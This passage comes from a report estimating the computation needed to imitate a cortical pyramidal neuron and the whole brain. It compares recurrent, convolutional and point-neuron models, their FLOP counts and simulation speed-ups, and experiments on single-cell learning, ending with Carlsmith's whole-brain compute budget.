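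| Expressive Leaky Memory, 20 memory units | 53,000 | 0.9918 | 0.64 | 1.1 × 10⁵ |
| The same, with inputs first summed by branch | 8,104 | 0.9924 | 0.64 | 3.7 × 10⁴ |

These networks imitate the same cell about equally well, yet their sizes differ by a factor of more than 1,000. The size of an imitation, including the five to eight layers that the convolutional network needed, therefore depends on the network's architecture as well as on the pyramidal cell. Most of the reduction comes from giving the network a memory. The LSTM has a memory but nothing specific to neurons, and it needs about 35 times fewer parameters than the convolutional network. The new model's design reduces the number of parameters by another factor of five, and summing the inputs by branch reduces it by a factor of six or seven.

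Making the recurrent networks larger hardly improves them. The LSTM levels off at an AUC of 0.9925 with 1.5 million parameters, and the new model at 0.9927 with or without the branch sums. Spieler and colleagues suggest that uncertainty in the data may set the limit. Timing could be one source, since the networks receive input in whole milliseconds while the simulation runs in much shorter steps. If 0.9927 is close to the best possible score, the standard of 0.991 is only slightly below the maximum. The choice of standard also affects how large a network is needed. An LSTM with half as many parameters reached 0.9898, so about 10 silent milliseconds in each second outscore the average spike, compared with 9 at 0.991.

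A point neuron did much worse on the same data. Spieler and colleagues fitted an integrate-and-fire neuron with a separate weight for each of the 1,278 inputs, a trained time constant and a bias. It reached an AUC of 0.9117, so it gave about 88 silent milliseconds in each second a higher score than the average spike. Its voltage error was 2.29 millivolts, so it explained only about 44 per cent of the variance. Adding an adaptive threshold made no difference, perhaps because the fitted neurons stayed below the threshold throughout. The simplest version of the new model, with one memory unit and no hidden layer, reached an AUC of 0.9255.

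In *BrainFuse*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) fitted the layer 5 cell with one weighted sum of the inputs that feeds either an integrate-and-fire or a Hodgkin-Huxley soma. The more realistic Hodgkin-Huxley version followed the voltage more closely in all four test conditions and predicted more of the spikes, but it still missed many under the standard input. Both versions probably fall short mainly because they sum the inputs across the whole dendritic tree in one linear step.

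### What the model needs to fit the cell

Spieler and colleagues removed or changed parts of the model to see which ones matter. The model needed between 10 and 20 memory units to meet the standard. With 10 units, its AUC was 0.988 without the branch sums and 0.989 with them. With 20, both versions met the standard, and going from 20 to 50 raised the AUC by less than 0.001.

Twenty variables is a lot compared with point neurons, which usually have one to four, but very few compared with the detailed simulation, which stores perhaps 13,000 numbers for the same cell (639 segments with about 20 each). Most of what the simulation tracks has little effect on when this cell fires, at least under random input.

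The time constants of the memory units had to be able to reach about 25 milliseconds, a typical value for the membrane of a cortical cell. Fixing every unit's time constant at 25 milliseconds also worked well enough, which is surprising because the cell's NMDA conductances decay over about 70 milliseconds. A likely explanation is that F reads the memory units and can restore their values as they decay, so a group of units can hold a value longer than any one could alone.

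The model became much less accurate when Spieler and colleagues removed the hidden layer, because F could then only add up its inputs. It also did worse with a small λ, which stops the memory from changing quickly around a spike.

These results apply to one design, and a different network might need more or fewer units to do the same job. The memory units don't correspond to particular channels or places on the dendrite, and Spieler and colleagues say that the model can't explain the cell's mechanism as a biophysical simulation can.

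### Why the branch version needs to know which synapses are neighbours

In the standard model, every hidden unit has a weight for every synapse, and these weights account for nearly all of its 53,000 parameters. The branch version first combines the traces into weighted sums, so F receives 45 sums instead of 1,278 traces. The data set lists the inputs in an order that usually puts neighbouring synapses next to each other, and each sum covers a window of 100 consecutive inputs in this list. The 45 windows are evenly spaced and overlap, so an average input falls into about 3.5 of them and has a separate weight in each. These 4,500 synaptic weights make up more than half of the branch version's 8,104 parameters.

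The version with 5,329 parameters uses windows of 65 inputs and 15 memory units, and reached an AUC of 0.9915.

Summing the inputs in a window discards which synapses were active. This does little harm if the synapses sit close together, because they share nearly the same voltage and their joint effect depends mostly on how many are active. If a window mixes synapses from distant parts of the tree, the same total could come from a cluster that triggers an NMDA spike or from scattered inputs that don't, and F can't distinguish the two. Accuracy fell when Spieler and colleagues disrupted the order of the inputs.

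Grouping the inputs requires knowing where every synapse is. Those locations are known for a simulated cell, but someone fitting a model to a real cell usually doesn't know them and would have to use the larger model or learn the grouping from the data.

Spieler and colleagues argue that the success of the branch version supports the idea that synapses on one branch combine almost linearly. But the windows are much longer than real branches. A window of 100 inputs covers at least 50 of the cell's 639 segments, or about a millimetre of dendrite, whereas an unbranched stretch has three or four segments on average. F also applies nonlinear functions to the sums, so a window's effect can still rise steeply with its total. The result therefore shows that imitating the cell well under evenly scattered random input doesn't require tracking single branches.

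### Counting the operations

A direct count gives close to the table's published figure of 1.1 × 10⁵ FLOPs for the standard model. The first layer of F takes 1,298 × 40 = 51,920 multiply-accumulates and the second takes 40 × 20 = 800, which at two FLOPs each come to about 105,000 FLOPs. Updating the 1,278 traces adds about 4,000. The total is about 1/160 of the convolutional network's.

In the branch version, F takes only (65 × 40) + (40 × 20) = 3,400 multiply-accumulates, or 6,800 FLOPs. Updating and summing the 4,500 synaptic traces takes the other 30,000. Counting parameters alone would give an estimate of about 16,000 FLOPs, less than half the actual total.

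A program can avoid most of the work on the synapses by merging them, as it can for simple synapses on a point neuron. Because all the traces fade at the same rate, one running total for each of the 40 hidden units can replace them. The program shrinks each total by 18 per cent every millisecond and adds a weight whenever a spike arrives. For the standard model, the rough count per millisecond is:

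- Adding 16 spikes to 40 totals and shrinking the totals takes about 700 FLOPs.
- Combining the 20 memory values with the hidden units, and the hidden units with the 20 updates, takes 3,200.
- The tanh functions, the memory updates and the readout take about 400.

The total is about 4,300 FLOPs. The branch version takes about 7,300 if the program keeps one running total per branch, because F still has to combine 45 sums with 40 hidden units every millisecond. It needs more arithmetic than the standard model but stores about 32 kilobytes of parameters instead of 210. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (Spieler, Martius and Levina, 2026) builds networks from a later version of the neuron that has no synaptic traces.

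At 4,300 FLOPs per millisecond, the imitation takes about 1,500 times fewer operations than the detailed simulation (6.4 million) and about 1,600 times fewer than the convolutional network when that network also skips zeros (7 million). It takes about four times as many as a two-layer network with 100 branches. Because a model that needs a similar number of operations to the two-layer network now predicts individual spikes of the full layer 5 cell, the earlier estimate that a simple layered network could stand in for a dendritic tree looks much more plausible.

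Like the convolutional network's count, this one is an upper bound and applies to one simulated cell under random input.

A network with few parameters can still need a lot of arithmetic. Ma, Li and Zhou (2023), in *Mapping Biological Neuron Dynamics into an Interpretable Two-layer Artificial Neural Network*, model the voltage at the soma as the sum of the responses to each synapse plus a correction for every pair:

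v = Σ vⱼ + Σ aⱼₖvⱼvₖ + v₀

Here vⱼ is the response to synapse j alone, aⱼₖ measures how much synapses j and k strengthen or weaken each other, and v₀ is the resting value. The trained values of aⱼₖ matched the interactions that Ma and colleagues measured by activating pairs of synapses in the simulation, which makes this network easier to interpret than most. The network explained 93 per cent of the variance in voltage below threshold for a layer 2/3 cell with AMPA and NMDA receptors. It predicted 78 per cent of the cell's spikes to within 10 milliseconds, and 82 per cent of the spikes it predicted were real.

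With 749 synapses, the network has about 280,000 pairs and needs about 560,000 FLOPs per millisecond. With the layer 5 cell's 1,278 synapses, it has 816,000 pairs and needs 1.6 million FLOPs per millisecond, about 15 times as many as the standard Expressive Leaky Memory model without the running totals. The number of FLOPs grows with the square of the number of synapses, but the tree argument suggests that a real dendrite doesn't need this growth.

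### Networks built for speed

Some researchers want a stand-in that makes large simulations faster, so they care more about running time than the number of operations. Oláh, Pedersen and colleagues (2022), in *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons*, compared five kinds of network on a simulated point neuron. Each network read the last 64 milliseconds of voltage and synaptic input and predicted the next voltage. Most followed the voltage well when the neuron couldn't fire, but when it could, four of the five predicted values near the average voltage and produced no spikes. One of the four was a convolutional network based on Beniaguev's. The task was harder than Beniaguev's in one respect, because the network had to reproduce the spike as part of the voltage, whereas Beniaguev's network gives a separate spike score.

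The design that worked combines convolutional and LSTM layers. Oláh and colleagues trained a larger version on a different group's detailed model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell, with 200 places for synapses. When this version predicted one millisecond ahead from the true voltages, its correlation with the simulation was 0.999. In a network simulation, however, the true voltages aren't available, so it must use its own earlier predictions. Its correlation then fell to 0.83 for the voltage below threshold. It predicted 67 per cent of the spikes to within 10 milliseconds, and 68 per cent of the spikes it predicted were real.

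The table gives the time in seconds to simulate 100 milliseconds of unconnected cells. Oláh and colleagues extrapolated part of the last row.

| Cells | Detailed simulation, one processor | Stand-in, one processor | Stand-in, graphics chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 186 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 5,800 | 14 | 1.2 |
| 5,000 | 628,000 | 901 | 12 |

For 5,000 cells, the network is about 52,000 times faster than the detailed simulation. It is 700 times faster on an ordinary processor, and moving it to a graphics chip makes it another 75 times faster. Little of this speedup is likely to come from doing less arithmetic. The first LSTM layer reads 64 × 128 = 8,192 values into 128 units with four sets of weights. That makes about 4.3 million weights and 8.5 million FLOPs per cell per millisecond, slightly more than the estimate for the detailed layer 5 cell of Hay and colleagues.

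As with the convolutional network, part of the gain comes from matrix multiplications, which suit graphics chips. *A NEST-based framework*, a paper on simulating cells with several compartments, reports that graphics chips give a gain of only 1.5 to 3 times for networks of point neurons.

The speed-up also depends on how slow the detailed simulation was. Oláh's simulation of one cell took 1,855 seconds per simulated second, while Amsalem and colleagues' simulation of the layer 5 cell took 58. In *Multitask learning of a biophysically-detailed neuron model*, Verhellen, Beshkov and colleagues (2024) simulated the layer 5 cell of Hay and colleagues at about 10 seconds per simulated second. The cells, synapses and processors differ, but compared with a simulation that fast, Oláh's stand-in would be about 400 times faster for 5,000 cells, rather than 52,000 times faster.

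The networks' speed still makes new experiments possible. Oláh and colleagues connected 150 of their imitation networks to study Rett syndrome, a genetic disorder that affects the connections between cortical cells. Simulating 250 milliseconds took 21 seconds, while the detailed simulation of 150 unconnected cells took 55 hours. At 21 seconds each, 2,500 runs with different connection strengths take about 15 hours. Adapting a network to a changed cell doesn't always require training from scratch. When a potassium channel in a point neuron was changed to open at a different voltage, retraining only the last layers for ten minutes was enough.

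Verhellen and colleagues wanted to predict the voltage in all 639 compartments, not just at the soma, because the currents along the dendrites determine the signals that electrodes pick up outside the cell. Their networks have 12 to 14 million parameters and predict one millisecond ahead from the previous 100. The most accurate one was typically off by 3.78 millivolts, or about 8 per cent of the variance, and reproduced a calcium spike in the apical dendrite and the somatic spikes that follow it. Attempts to directly predict the cell's output spikes failed, although spikes were visible in the predicted voltage.

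The paper's headline speed-up of about 100 times is for a simpler, less accurate network. Simulating 1,000 cells for 100 milliseconds took 11 seconds with that network and 365 seconds with the most accurate one, compared with about 1,000 seconds for the detailed simulation, which ran the cells one after another. On this hardware, the most accurate network was therefore less than three times faster than the detailed simulation.

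Speed-ups of thousands of times are easier to reach when the input is simple. Ghafourpour, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale*, trained one network for each of three types of human inhibitory cell, using hundreds of detailed models per type. A few measured features, such as spike height, specify which model the network should imitate. On one gaming GPU, the network ran 1,940 times faster than the detailed simulation, or 3,640 times faster when it handled five predictions at once. The cells received only a constant current into the soma, so the network did not have to reproduce the effects of thousands of synapses.

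Ghafourpour and colleagues found that the network's voltages differed from the detailed models' by 1.7 to 2.7 per cent, depending on the cell type, while the detailed models' voltages differed from recordings of the real cells by 13 to 24 per cent. The comparison with real cells used only one or two recordings per cell. Even so, improving the detailed models would probably bring these networks closer to real neurons than copying the current models more closely.

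## Whether a neuron's complexity helps with tasks

The FLOP counts so far measure how much computation it takes to predict a neuron, which may be more than the useful computation the neuron does. As Carlsmith points out, predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, but that doesn't make the hurricane as useful for computing. Researchers have therefore tested how well complex neurons perform tasks. When trained with a simple learning rule, a detailed model of a pyramidal cell sorts patterns about as well as a point neuron, but stronger training methods let it solve harder problems. In artificial networks with a fixed number of parameters, moderately complex neurons do better than either very simple or very complex ones.

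### Predicting a system and using it

A V100 graphics chip performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Simulating the voltages in every transistor would take far more, but that wouldn't mean the chip does more than 10¹⁴ FLOP/s of useful arithmetic. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*, Christiano argues that a good method of estimating the brain's compute should, when applied to a digital chip, give one FLOP for each FLOP the chip performs. Nobody knows whether a neuron's ion channels are more like the chip's arithmetic or more like the physics of its transistors.

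The compute needed to predict a neuron's output sets an upper limit on the compute its useful work requires. Carlsmith argues that a process inside a cell can matter to a task only if it changes the signals the cell sends to others. A network that reproduces those signals therefore does everything the cell does for the rest of the brain. The imitation of the layer 5 cell that uses the fewest FLOPs, the Expressive Leaky Memory neuron of Spieler and colleagues, takes about 4,300 per simulated millisecond. The simulated cell's useful work could require much less than this, but it can't require more unless real inputs bring out behaviour that the random test inputs did not.

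Christiano found it hard to name any function for which the Hodgkin-Huxley model is a useful building block because of a feature simpler models lack. But he also expected the brain to be efficient at some tasks. He compares it to a 1960s computer, which probably ran some nearly optimal algorithms, such as ones for sorting. If the brain performs enough different tasks, at least one of them probably uses a large share of the brain's resources in a nearly optimal way. This argument limits how wasteful the whole brain can be, but doesn't show whether the useful computation happens inside neurons or between them.

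### Few bits in, few bits out

A neuron's output contains very little information, but this doesn't mean the neuron does little computation. If a cell fires once a second and the timing of the spike matters to the millisecond, the spike can fall in any of 1,000 one-millisecond slots and carries about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10). If the timing matters to the microsecond, this only doubles to about 20 bits.

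That doesn't follow, because some problems with short questions and short answers need a lot of work in between. Christiano's example is Boolean satisfiability, which asks whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The answer is a single bit, but trying every combination for 50 variables takes about 10¹⁵ attempts, and most computer scientists think no method does much better on the hardest formulas. Similarly, a 600-digit number and its prime factors each fit in about 2,000 bits, but finding the factors with standard methods takes an enormous amount of computation.

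These examples show that a small output can require a lot of computation, but they aren't evidence that neurons do that much. The successful imitations are evidence that they don't, since a few thousand FLOPs per millisecond are enough to predict the simulated layer 5 cell under random input.

### Teaching one cell to recognise digits

Beniaguev and colleagues proposed using their seven-layer network to teach a layer 5 pyramidal cell a task the network can do, such as classifying handwritten digits. This would directly test whether the cell can do what the network can. Carlsmith says that success on a task thought to need a very large network would be very strong evidence that neurons can do more than simple models allow. Christiano was very sceptical that a single cortical neuron could classify digits.

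Nobody can yet control thousands of synapses on a living cell, so researchers have tried similar tasks in simulation. Moldwin and Segev (2020), in *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*, trained the layer 5 cell model of Hay and colleagues with the perceptron rule, a learning method designed for a unit that adds up weighted inputs and compares the sum with a threshold. The cell had 1,000 excitatory synapses, and each random input pattern activated 200 of them once, all at the same moment. The cell had to fire within 100 milliseconds for half of the patterns and stay silent for the rest. The rule strengthened every active synapse when the cell wrongly stayed silent and weakened them, though never below zero, when it wrongly fired.

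The cell and a threshold unit, both with only excitatory inputs, each learned 100 patterns perfectly. The table shows accuracy for the harder versions of the task, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Model and location of the synapses | 1,000 patterns | 2,000 patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold unit | 100% | 77% |
| Detailed cell, soma | 100% | 76% |
| Detailed cell, basal dendrites | 100% | 75% |
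| Detailed cell, apical tuft | 62% | 55.8% |
| Detailed cell, apical tuft, synapses that inject a fixed current | 98.5% | 74.5% |

With synapses spread over the whole tree, the detailed cell scored 70.5 per cent on 2,000 patterns.

The tuft did badly because its synapses could not affect the soma strongly enough. An excitatory synapse can't raise the local voltage beyond about 0 millivolts, however many channels open, and little of that rise reaches the soma. The rule pushed the strength of tuft synapses far beyond the range measured in real cells, with little benefit. Replacing them with synapses that inject a fixed current removed the limit and most of the loss in performance. The tuft did better on a second task, in which the cell had to tell apart noisy versions of two patterns. When the noise changed 100 of the 1,000 inputs, the tuft scored 81.8 per cent and the threshold unit scored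 85 per cent.

Simulating the detailed cell's response to one pattern takes about 5 × 10⁷ FLOPs, given 191 dendritic compartments, 1,000 time steps and about 250 FLOPs per compartment per step. The threshold unit only adds 200 weights and makes one comparison, so the cell's simulation takes roughly 250,000 times as many FLOPs for equal or worse accuracy. But the perceptron rule trains the cell as if it were a point neuron, and does not place two inputs on the same branch so that they strengthen each other. The patterns also contained no timing information for the cell to use.

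Jones and Kording (2020), in *Can Single Neurons Solve MNIST?*, gave the branches a larger role but left out the biophysics. In their model, simple nonlinear units combine the inputs in pairs, further units combine those results in pairs, and so on until one output remains. For each image collection, they trained the model to distinguish the two classes that a linear classifier separated least well. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, these were 3 and 5.

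| Model | Weights | Accuracy, 3 or 5 | Accuracy, two kinds of colour photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | About 1,000 | 87.5% | 52.5% |
| One tree | 2,047 (6,143 for photos) | 92.2% | 56.1% |
| Fully connected network of the same size | 2,050 (6,146 for photos) | 95.5% | 55.9% |
| 32 trees with the same inputs | 65,504 (196,576 for photos) | 96.4% | 57.8% |

On the digits, one tree made over a third fewer errors than the linear classifier, with about twice as many weights. An ordinary network of the same size, with two hidden units, made even fewer errors. Branches therefore helped with this task, but a machine doesn't need to copy them to get the benefit. The 32-tree version has more connections per input than a real neuron, since the study cites about four synapses from one axon onto a given cell. The trees could also have negative connections between branches, which real dendrites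 can't. Telling two digits apart is also easier than classifying handwritten digits in general, which was the original proposal.

### Training the dendrites

Some tasks are impossible for any threshold unit. The standard example is exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. If each input alone is enough to pass the threshold, the two together pass it by even more, so the unit also responds when both are on. A single branch of a human dendrite can compute XOR.

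Beniaguev (2023), in *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*, trained a whole simulated cell on this problem using a network that imitates the cell. A program can calculate how a small change to one input would affect the network's predicted spikes, which is hard to do for the detailed cell itself, and use the result to decide where on the dendrites to place each synapse. The thesis presents this as a first attempt and discusses its technical challenges.

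TwinProp uses the same idea to adjust both the strength and the location of synapses. According to the abstract of its preprint, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, a detailed model of a rat layer 5 cell trained this way classified natural images and sounds much more accurately than a perceptron or an integrate-and-fire neuron. It also solved XOR and ten-bit parity, the task of determining whether an odd number of ten inputs are on. Its performance reportedly fell markedly without the dendrites' nonlinear mechanisms or their branching structure.

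The TwinProp result is the best evidence so far that a pyramidal cell's complexity can help it perform tasks, and it makes Christiano's doubt seem less justified, at least for simulated cells. It also suggests that Moldwin and Segev's cell matched a point neuron because of its training rather than a fixed limit on what it can do. But TwinProp relies on a network that calculates the effect of every synapse, and it is unclear whether a living cell could find the same arrangement with its own learning rules.

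The neuron's success on these tasks also doesn't show that matching its work takes much computation. A computer can find the parity of ten bits with nine XOR operations. Any yes-or-no function of ten binary inputs can be stored as a table of 1,024 answers and computed with one lookup.

### Many simple neurons or fewer complex ones

A single cell's abilities matter less if a few simple neurons could do the same work for less. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026), Spieler and colleagues tested this by dividing a fixed number of trainable parameters between the number of neurons and the complexity of each. They built their networks from a version of the Expressive Leaky Memory neuron, whose complexity depends mainly on its number of memory units. The budget is:

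P = N(kₑ + k_c)

N is the number of neurons, kₑ is the number of parameters inside each neuron, and k_c is the number of weights on its incoming connections.

One task was to add two spoken digits, encoded as spikes in 700 channels. The other was to predict the next character in Wikipedia text. Adding neurons, memory units per neuron or connections improved the results when the other two stayed fixed. On the digit task, about 150 neurons or about 10 memory units were enough to approach the best earlier accuracy of 83 per cent.

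With a fixed parameter budget, performance on both tasks peaked at an intermediate neuron complexity. On the text task, the best network at the smaller budget had 512 neurons with 15 memory units each. When the budget quadrupled, the best network had 1,024 neurons with 25 units each. The number of neurons doubled, and the number of parameters per neuron, including connections, rose by a similar factor of about 1.8.

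The pattern hardly changed when Spieler and colleagues instead fixed the FLOPs at 7.6 million per character. Fixing the training time at nine hours moved the peak towards larger neurons, because graphics chips handle a few large matrices faster than many small ones. The peak also appeared in networks with two hidden layers and in networks whose recurrent layer had no connections between neurons. On the digit task, it was sharper when the neurons could send only spikes.

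To explain the peak, Spieler and colleagues estimate how much useful information a layer carries:

I = ½ Σ log₂(1 + s/iᵝ), where s = (γkₑ)ᵅ

The sum has one term per neuron, from i = 1 to N. The signal-to-noise ratio, s, rises with the complexity of each neuron up to a ceiling. The exponent β describes how redundant the neurons are. When β is larger, each additional neuron contributes less. The constant γ converts parameters into signal quality.

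The measured values of α and β are about 0.07 and 1.2, so adding parameters in either way has steeply diminishing returns. For the network with 512 neurons and 15 memory units, doubling the number of neurons raises I by about 6 per cent and doubles the parameter budget. Doubling the parameters inside each neuron raises I by between 4 and 5 per cent but increases the budget by only about 77 per cent, because the connections stay the same. The two gains are nearly equal per parameter, as expected at the peak. After calibration at one budget, the formula's predictions for other budgets had a correlation of 0.98 with the results.

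Spieler and colleagues also tested transformers, the networks behind today's language models, by varying the number and size of their attention heads, the parallel units that gather information from earlier text. For a given total number of parameters, one head size again worked best, but it stayed at about 16 dimensions as the total grew, and the extra parameters went into more heads. The finding that larger networks favour more complex units may therefore be specific to certain designs.

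### Complexity can make up for poor wiring

In the networks of Spieler and colleagues, each neuron received a random selection of the available inputs. Real sensory neurons are more selective, and a cell in the auditory system, for instance, responds mostly to a limited range of frequencies. Adorante, Spieler and Levina (2026), in *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity*, tested whether such selectivity changes how much a neuron's complexity helps.

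They used the same kind of network to compare random inputs with an equal number of organised inputs, which were chosen by frequency for spoken digits, by direction of motion for hand gestures and by position for images of objects. The organised inputs improved accuracy only when the organisation suited the task. Grouping inputs by motion helped with gestures but not objects, and grouping them by position helped with objects but not gestures. Scrambling the order of the frequencies or directions before assigning the inputs removed the advantage.

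The advantage shrank as the neurons gained memory units. On spoken digits, it disappeared at the highest complexity tested, but on gestures a small gap remained. Networks that connected every neuron to every input had more parameters but did worse on new examples than networks with good wiring, and a penalty that pushed most input weights to zero closed only part of the gap.

Some of the benefit of complex neurons in randomly wired networks may therefore come from compensating for bad wiring. If cortical cells already receive well-chosen inputs, additional complexity might help them less than it helped the networks of Spieler and colleagues. This concern applies directly to their adding task, which also used the spoken-digit recordings. It is less clear whether it applies to text, where the inputs have no natural order like frequency or position.

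### What trained networks can show about cortex

These experiments show that internal complexity can be worth the extra computation, even when that computation is measured in FLOPs. They can't show that cortical neurons are complex for this reason. The networks learned by working backwards through the whole sequence to calculate how each weight affected the error, and cortical cells aren't known to learn this way. The experiments also limited the number of parameters, while the brain's limits include energy. As Spieler and colleagues acknowledge, the number of parameters doesn't directly measure energy use, so the best balance in cortex could be quite different.

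The memory units don't stand for particular channels, so a network's benefiting from 25 of them doesn't show that cortex benefits from NMDA receptors or calcium channels. To test that, researchers would have to remove the receptors or channels from a working circuit and measure the effect on the task. TwinProp offers a version of this test for a single simulated cell.

The best number of memory units per neuron depends on the size of the network, so the match between the best networks' 15 to 25 and the 20 or so needed to imitate the layer 5 cell doesn't show that evolution found the same optimum. Spieler and colleagues give a rule in which the number of memory units grows roughly as half the square root of the number of neurons. Applied to the brain's 86 billion neurons, the rule would give each one almost 150,000 memory units. Spieler and colleagues expect it to fail long before that, at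 around 70 units on the text task, after which extra parameters would help more if used to add neurons.

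## From one cell to the whole brain

Simulating a human brain's worth of neurons in real time takes between 10¹³ and 10²⁴ FLOP/s, depending on the neuron model. The top figure comes from a misleading speed comparison. Counting the operations in the detailed model behind that figure gives 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s. That is probably still five to ten times too high, because the model represents a layer 5 pyramidal cell and most human neurons are far smaller.

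### Multiplying by 10¹¹ neurons

A model that uses one FLOP per simulated millisecond needs 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons. The table applies this conversion to the models from the earlier sections. "Own count" marks per-cell figures that come from the operation counts in those sections, not from a published total.

| Model of each neuron | FLOPs per simulated ms | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons | Source of the per-cell figure |
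|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial unit, updated every 10 ms | 0.1 | 10¹³ | Carlsmith |
| Izhikevich, 1 ms steps | 13 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | Izhikevich |
| Two-layer network with 100 branches | 1,120 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | Own count |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, 0.1 ms steps | 1,200 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | Izhikevich |
| Two compartments | 2,400–24,000 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ to 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | Own count |
| Recurrent network, merged synapses | 4,300 | 4.3 × 10¹⁷ | Own count |
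| Recurrent network, inputs summed by branch | 37,000 | 3.7 × 10¹⁸ | Spieler and colleagues |
| Layer 5 cell cut to 50 compartments | 5 × 10⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁹ | Own count |
| Layer 5 cell model, counted by compartment | 2.7 × 10⁶ to 2.3 × 10⁷ | 2.7 × 10²⁰ to 2.3 × 10²¹ | Own count |
| Convolutional network, seven layers | 1.8 × 10⁷ | 1.8 × 10²¹ | Carlsmith |
| Layer 5 cell model, inferred from a speed-up | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁴ | Carlsmith |

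The rows for single units and two compartments cover only neuron updates. Delivering spikes, at one addition per spike, adds 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which matters for the Izhikevich model but barely changes the Hodgkin-Huxley total.

The convolutional network needs up to 4,000 times as much compute as the recurrent networks that imitate the same cell, so a brain estimate of 10²¹ FLOP/s based on it mostly reflects the inefficiency of that network design.

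Some of the lower totals are within the peak speed of existing machines. The LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen has 22,680 nodes with a peak of about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each, or 2.7 × 10¹⁸ in all. But *CerebroSim*, a simulation of 86 billion neurons on 18,432 of those nodes, sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 1 per cent of the nodes' combined peak. At that efficiency, simulating every neuron in the brain in real time with the Hodgkin-Huxley model would take a machine with a peak of about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

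### Carlsmith's budget

Carlsmith splits the work of matching a brain into synaptic transmission, firing decisions (whether and when each cell spikes), learning, and all other signalling.

For synaptic transmission, he multiplies 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by an average rate of 0.1 to 1 spike a second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arriving spikes a second. Many earlier estimates assumed rates near 100 spikes a second. He uses a lower rate mainly because of the brain's limited energy supply. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per cortical neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

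Each arriving spike takes at least 1 FLOP, to add a synaptic weight. Carlsmith sets the upper figure at 100 FLOPs, which covers the 40 that the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows for the rise and fall of a synapse's current and leaves some room for whatever else the simple model misses. The estimate for synaptic transmission is therefore 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The range for firing decisions happens to be the same. The low end comes from an artificial unit updated every 10 milliseconds, and the high end comes from a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron. His default is the Izhikevich model, at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

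Carlsmith thinks a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron would be more than is needed to match the brain. Simpler models had predicted spikes fairly well, and apart from the convolutional network he saw little positive evidence that dendrites change this conclusion. Artificial networks also perform complex tasks with very simple units, and swapping one nonlinear function for another often makes little difference, which suggests that the exact dynamics of a spike may not matter much. He has the impression that a large share of the computational neuroscientists who have taken a position, perhaps a majority, would agree.

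Small circuits with a known function give this view some support. In locusts, the dendrites and cell body of a neuron involved in avoiding collisions appear to compute logarithms and a multiplication, which a program could do directly in a few operations. In crabs and lobsters, about 30 neurons produce the rhythms that drive the stomach muscles. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit and found that very different cell properties and synapse strengths could give nearly the same output.

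Carlsmith suspects a program could generate the stomach rhythms without a neuron model. But Eve Marder, who studies the circuit, told him that its biophysics helps it switch smoothly between rhythms, which most models can't do.

Research since 2020 has weakened the main evidence for a higher budget. The convolutional network was his chief example of a neuron that takes a lot of compute to simulate, and the recurrent network now does the same job with 4.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain, only about four times the top of his range. The 1,200 FLOPs per millisecond he allows for a Hodgkin-Huxley soma would also be enough for a two-layer neuron with 100 branches, so a modeller could use his upper budget to simulate dendrites instead of ion channels.

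Overall, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software, and he sees a less than 10 per cent chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. He bases the upper figure partly on the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. Anders Sandberg used this minimum and the brain's 20 watts to calculate a limit of roughly 10²² irreversible operations a second. The 10²⁴ FLOP/s in the last row of the table is about 100 times this limit. If the limit holds, the brain can't be doing that much useful computation, even if simulating its physics took that many FLOP/s.

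### Experts who expected more

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts, who disagreed about how much detail a neuron model needs. Anthony Zador thought integrate-and-fire neurons, or something like them, would be adequate. Stephen Larson thought this unlikely, and said that while nobody knows how much a model can leave out, people should plan for the worst case.

Some of the disagreement is about evolution. Two experts argued that early neurons probably did something very simple, and that evolution has since recombined them without adding much computation inside each cell. Erik De Schutter argued instead that evolution works by adding complexity, and that the complexity is there for good reasons. Eric Jonas, another neuroscientist, had heard no convincing argument for a limit on how much information a neuron can store.

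Carlsmith warns that his sample may lean towards low estimates, because people sympathetic to them were probably more likely to end up talking to him. Many of the experts also said that opinions on this question, sometimes including their own, come partly from gut feeling, training, or the wish for one's own research to matter.

Larson works on OpenWorm, a project to simulate the nematode *C. elegans*. The worm has 302 neurons, and a map of their connections has existed since 1986, but Larson told Carlsmith that no model captures even half of its behaviour. Modellers lack knowledge of how the cells behave, and compute can't be the main obstacle. If each neuron were as complex as the layer 5 cell model, at 6.4 million FLOPs per millisecond, simulating them all would take 302 × 6.4 × 10⁹ = 1.9 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or about 2 per cent of the peak of one V100 graphics chip.

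### Levels of emulation

Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 what it would take to emulate a brain at different levels of detail. Carlsmith, who considers the figures very rough, gives these:

| Level of detail | FLOP/s in real time |
|---|---|
| Activity of populations of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Spiking neural network | 10¹⁸ |
| Metabolome (the chemicals inside the cells) | 10²⁵ |
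| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

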